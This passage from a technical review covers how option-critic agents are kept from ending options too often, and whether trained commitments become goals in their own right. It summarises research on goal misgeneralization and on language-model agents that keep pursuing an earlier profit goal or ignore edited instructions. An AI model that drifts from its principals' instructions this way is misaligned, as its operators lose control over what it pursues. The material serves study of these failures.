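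During training, an agent with ζ = 0 runs even a stale option to its end. An agent that acts with β = 1 can leave on the next step if its estimates favour another option, without having to overcome a margin or wait for a learned β to rise. But it still has to learn that the values have changed, and it has no protection against errors in its estimates. If it keeps learning in a changing environment, it also has to decide when to explore with long options and when to act with short ones.

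### A limit on the number of stops

A deliberation cost penalizes each termination. In Hindsight Off-policy Options, Wulfmeier and colleagues instead limit the number of terminations, which is closer to the budget that Harb and colleagues started from. The method learns from stored sequences of states and actions. It treats the options behind those actions as unknown and calculates how likely each one is at every step. To enforce the limit, it also counts terminations in this calculation and excludes every possible history that has too many.

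Wulfmeier and colleagues allowed two terminations in a sequence of eight steps. If the termination probability β were 0.5 everywhere, options would terminate 3.5 times on average during the seven steps after the first, and the probability of two or fewer terminations would be only 23%. Training uses only histories within this limit, so the agent learns to act well while keeping its options longer. Wulfmeier and colleagues call this a limit on switches, although it also counts terminations after which the selector picks the same option again.

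A limit is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. It may not need much tuning, since higher and lower limits gave comparable results in the standard tests. However, it is strict only within the calculation, and the trained agent can still end options more often when it acts. The table shows how often agents switched options in tasks where a simulated body had to reach one of three targets. In some versions, only the selector and the termination functions received information about which target was correct.

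| Body | Target known to option policies: no limit | With limit | Target hidden from option policies: no limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 19.6% | 2.0% | 34.6% | 14.2% |
| Four legs, two joints each | 26.8% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 14.1% |
| Four legs, three joints each | 33.6% | 18.5% | 40.3% | 16.7% |

The limit reduced switching in every case, and the agents could still complete the task. Performance improved considerably only when agents with trained options had to learn a new, harder task.

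An agent trained this way can leave a stale option for any gain, however small, as long as it stays within the limit on stops. A deliberation cost would discourage the same stop if it gained less than η. But the limit can prevent useful stops when several options become stale in quick succession. If the limit is two stops per eight steps, the calculation excludes histories with a third stop in that window, even if that stop would have gained a lot. A deliberation cost would allow all three as long as each gained more than η.

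Hindsight Off-policy Options can also find better alternatives sooner, because each stored sequence updates all the options, not just the one that was running. This could shorten one of the delays that long options cause. But after a sudden change, the stored sequences would reflect the old conditions until new experience replaced them. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks but not a change partway through a task, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

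### The methods side by side

The results in this table come from different tasks and different comparison agents, so they don't establish a ranking.

| Method | What keeps options long | Main result | What happens to a stale option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | The same cost η for every termination | Higher scores in most Atari settings | The agent learns to stay while the gap is below η |
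| Duration-based charge | A cost that starts at 1 and falls with age | More reward than with no charge in four tasks, but very long paths in the four rooms | Hard to leave at first, easier later |
| Lead-based charge | A cost equal to the option's lead over its best rival | Shortest paths in the four rooms and fastest recovery in Pinball | No margin, but the values, the charge and β all have to adjust |
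| Termination Critic | An objective that favours a few predictable endings | Better learning than A2OC in the four rooms | Runs to its usual end |
| Off-policy termination | Long options during training only | Found better routes than complete options allowed in the grid with cliffs | Runs to its end in training; when acting with β = 1, the agent can leave once its values change |
| Limit on terminations | A maximum number of stops per training sequence | Large gains only with options trained beforehand | No margin, but training ignores stops beyond the limit |

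## Does a trained commitment become a goal in its own right?

Suppose an agent is walking to the east door when the goal moves into the room it is about to leave, and the agent keeps walking. It could have an intrinsic subgoal, meaning that it values the option's outcome, here being in the doorway, whether or not that outcome helps with the task. A deliberation cost can produce the same behaviour without such a subgoal. In charged continuation, the agent stays with its option because stopping would incur the deliberation cost η. In stop avoidance, it chooses actions that keep it out of states where it would have to stop.

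### What each setting of λ can produce

With λ = 0, the charge affects only the termination function β and does not train the option policies to prefer one action over another. The agent can therefore learn charged continuation from the charge, but not stop avoidance.

With λ = γ, the option policies learn from the charges too, because Harb and colleagues subtract them from the task reward. Suppose a ten-step route leads to a reward of 1, and every option has to stop in a cell halfway along it. A detour around that cell takes eleven steps. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.904 and the detour is worth 0.895, so an agent with λ = 0 learns to take the direct route. With λ = γ and η = 0.02, the charge for stopping is 0.019 after discounting, which lowers the direct route's value to 0.885. The agent then learns to take the detour, giving up some task reward to avoid a termination.

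Neither setting rewards the agent for being in the doorway. The charge depends only on the probability that the option stops, so an option that circles inside the room forever avoids it just as well as one that reaches the door. Ending the episode also incurs no charge, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* explicitly sets the charge to zero on the last step. Older methods that marked a doorway and trained an option to reach it gave the option its own objective. In an agent with a deliberation cost, an intrinsic subgoal would have to arise as a side effect of training.

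### Intentions that resist reconsideration

In his influential account of commitment, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans and argued that they resist reconsideration. Someone who has decided to take the morning train doesn't normally reopen the question whenever a bus goes past. Keeping to the decision saves time for other decisions and lets her and other people plan around the journey. The first benefit is similar to the one Harb and colleagues cite when they justify the deliberation cost by appeal to limited computation.

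Bratman denied that deciding to do something gives a person a new reason of the ordinary kind to do it. If it did, a bad plan could justify itself once somebody adopted it. A deliberation cost with λ = 0 fits this view fairly well, because it makes an option harder to leave without making its outcome more valuable. A deliberation cost with λ = γ fits less well, because it also changes how much each option is worth to the agent.

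Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned parts of this account into formal logic by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe two versions of commitment. An agent with a fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds, for example that the reason for having the goal no longer applies.

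Persistence is instrumental if it ends when the reason for it no longer holds, and intrinsic if it continues even though the agent has registered the change. For example, an agent may commit to reaching the east doorway when going through it helps the agent reach the goal. If the goal then moves into the room the agent is in, the agent can still reach the doorway, but going through it no longer helps. An agent whose commitment depends on that reason turns back, while a fanatical one walks on to the door.

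The last condition is hard to check in an option-critic agent because the agent has no explicit beliefs, and the critic's estimates are the closest equivalent. An agent may keep walking because those estimates are out of date, because the gap between V and Q is smaller than η, or because β is still low from earlier training. None of these explanations requires the agent to value the doorway, so a researcher would have to rule out all of them before concluding that it does.

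Once its value estimates and termination function β have caught up, an agent trained with a deliberation cost η falls between the two kinds of commitment. It stays with an option after the reason for it is gone only if choosing again would gain less than η.

### How a subgoal could become intrinsic

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) warn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. The learned objective may differ from the training objective, because several objectives can lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. It isn't obvious that this applies to A2OC's option policies, which turn the last four frames into action probabilities without explicit search.

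*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents that remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Agents trained with few keys kept collecting keys they had no use for when keys were plentiful. Collecting keys looks very much like a means that became a goal in its own right, and this happened without a deliberation cost.

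The same ambiguity can arise with options. If the goal is always beyond the east door during training, an agent that values the doorway and an agent that values the goal earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other. A deliberation cost might make the problem worse, because it reinforces staying with an option for longer, separately from task reward, and this habit can persist after the task ends.

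Longer runs could also have the opposite effect. If the door is useful in some training episodes and useless in others, an agent that completes the useless trips earns less reward on them, and its critic can learn when the door matters. The variety of the training tasks therefore probably matters more than η.

The strongest evidence against an intrinsic subgoal is that the deliberation cost is limited. An agent that valued the doorway for its own sake would have no reason to give up on it exactly when the gap exceeds η.

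Retraining without the charge should also remove the persistence it created, although this can be slow. For example, suppose the learning rate is the original four-rooms value of 0.25, an option's termination probability β is 0.01 in some state, and choosing again there is worth 0.01 more than continuing. With a charge of η = 0.02, β keeps falling. With η = 0, it rises, but takes about 43,000 arrivals in that state to reach 0.5. If the option is still the best one and the selector is greedy, β doesn't change without the charge. An agent may therefore remain persistent long after the charge is removed, because training pushes β back up slowly or not at all.

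### Language-model agents that keep an earlier goal

Some of the most direct experiments on subgoals that outlast their purpose use language-model agents. These agents were trained without a deliberation cost, so the results concern persistence in general and can't show what effect η has.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. They gave each agent a simulated investment fund to manage and the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but instructed it to maximize profits first, until the fund reached a required size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell its high-emission stocks and invest in low-emission ones. They tested four models with 20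 random seeds each and varied the length of the profit phase.

All four models drifted further from the original goal after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, and after 64 steps it fell only slightly short in selling old stocks. In general, the models were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones. For example, when nobody was pressing Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue profit, it made almost no unsuitable new investments, but it kept more of its old stocks after longer profit phases.

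This pattern looks more like an option that continues by default than a new goal. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should also have bought profitable stocks with its new money.

In another test, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had written during the profit phase with random strings, so the record contained no example of pursuing profit. Drift still increased with the number of these random examples, which also suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in the text. But the evidence is weak, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The score also counts a failure to invest as drift, so an agent that copied the random strings would get the highest possible score without pursuing any goal.

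Some evidence points the other way. When the agents also received messages pressing them to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini named a goal closer to profit than to emissions in a large majority of runs. But this answer could also be a continuation of the pattern in the text. Arike and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal states, and they studied only goals given in instructions, not goals acquired in training.

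*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the two goals, making emissions cuts the temporary one. Most of the newer models recognized when to switch. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, which had spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and had kept pursuing it for another 10 steps after it should have stopped. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones.

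Menon and colleagues also had an agent maximize profits for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions, without announcing the change, to say that it should minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the reason for the old goal had lapsed, but an agent can act on that only if it notices. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two models had missed the edit or ignored it. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting switched reliably, which makes it more likely that the two models had missed the edit.

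An agent can also lose a goal without replacing it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift" from "binding drift". In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text the model later works from. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the model no longer connects the goal to the object it concerns. Either could leave an agent continuing its old behaviour without valuing the result.

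### Training that makes old actions harder to drop

The experiments with investment funds changed the agent's situation but not its training. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects persistence. They took situations from recorded tasks, replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and left everything else unchanged. For instance, if an agent was about to choose a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. They counted how often the agent still took the recorded action.

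The table gives this percentage before and after training for some of their models. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, ScienceWorld of simple experiments, and WebShop of online purchases. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce recorded responses.

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
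| Ministral-8B | Imitation | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Imitation | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 1.4 → 12.6 | 0.5 → 2.6 | 10.0 → 34.8 |

Imitation training increased persistence in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. Part of the increase may come from models learning the required answer format, since Liu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as not repeating the old action. But persistence also rose in 20 of 21 combinations between the 20th and the 800th training step, when format should matter less. Reinforcement learning also increased persistence in all three environments, although Liu and colleagues tested it on only one model.

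Telling the model to pay attention to the task may not be enough. Liu and colleagues trained another model on examples that restated the task before every action, and its persistence still rose. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it should put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task had required.

These results support the idea that a trained habit can outlast its task. They don't show that the models valued the old outcome, because Liu and colleagues scored only the next action. A model with an intrinsic subgoal would pursue the old outcome even when that required a different action.

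Another of their experiments makes habit a more likely explanation, because the situation was enough to keep the model acting without a stated goal. They replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and allowed the model to ask what it should do. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 99.7% of its responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when there was no obvious next step.

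Liu and colleagues also reduced the persistence through training. During reinforcement learning, they copied some of the unsuccessful responses, paired each copy with a similar but different task, and trained the model to make the response less likely for that task too. This lowered persistence from 12.6% to 8.6% in ALFWorld and from 34.8% to 28.4% in WebShop, but both figures stayed well above the untrained model's.

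Outside supervision can also help. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) define goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film. They trained a second model to watch the agent and intervene when doing so seemed likely to change the result. With an average of 0.93 interventions per task, performance on seven question-answering tests rose by 6.66 points. If a single message can redirect an agent, its attachment to the subgoal is probably weak. However, some of the improvement may have come from useful advice rather than from ending a subgoal the agent no longer needed.

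### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test options trained with a deliberation cost more directly, because they can control the cost, the task and the options separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts in a four-rooms task where the east door no longer helps.

| Test | Charged continuation | Stop avoidance | Intrinsic subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove η, reset β and retrain β | Persistence disappears | Detours remain until the critic and option policies relearn | The agent still heads for the door |
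| Put a penalty in the doorway | The agent leaves once the gap exceeds η | The agent leaves once the loss outweighs the charges it avoids | The agent accepts larger losses, whatever η was |
| Offer another option that reaches the door sooner | The agent ignores it | The agent ignores it | The agent takes it |
| Force options to stop in a cell on the route | No detour | A detour around the cell | No detour unless stopping delays the agent |

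Removing η from a trained agent has no effect unless training continues, because η appears only in the learning updates. Resetting β to 0.5 would avoid the long wait for a very low β to recover. Researchers should keep the option policies and the critic fixed at first, because retraining them on task reward could erase an intrinsic subgoal before the test detected it.

Reversing the value of the subgoal raises a similar problem, since the agent has to know about the penalty without relearning everything. During training, red doorways in the other rooms could carry penalties, with darker shades for larger ones. Researchers could then freeze the agent and turn the east doorway red. If the agent avoids red doorways elsewhere but still walks into this one, ignorance of the penalty is a less likely explanation. They should repeat the test with agents trained at different values of η. If η causes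 the persistence, doubling it should roughly double the loss the agent tolerates.

Offering another route to the same outcome is the most informative test, because a deliberation cost applies to leaving an option, while the value of an outcome should carry over to any option that produces it. The door must be useless for the task; otherwise, an agent with no intrinsic subgoal would also take the shortcut.

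Researchers could also look for an intrinsic subgoal inside the agent. If the critic receives the goal's position as an input, they can compare its value estimates for the doorway across many goal positions. A critic that has learned the task should give the doorway a high value only when it is on the way to the goal. If the estimate is high for every goal position, even after training with many of them, the agent has something closer to a value for the doorway itself.

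Harb and colleagues, Leal and colleagues, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* don't report any of these tests. The nearest result comes from the Pinball test with the moved goal, where all ten agents with a fixed charge and γ = 0.999 eventually recovered, so their old behaviour didn't persist indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, eight of ten recovered. The other two may never have learned the task, because two of ten also failed when the obstacles changed but the goal didn't move. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* doesn't report where the ball went after the goal moved. Recording how often it returned to the old goal, especially after the agent had found the new one, would be a simple first check for an intrinsic subgoal.
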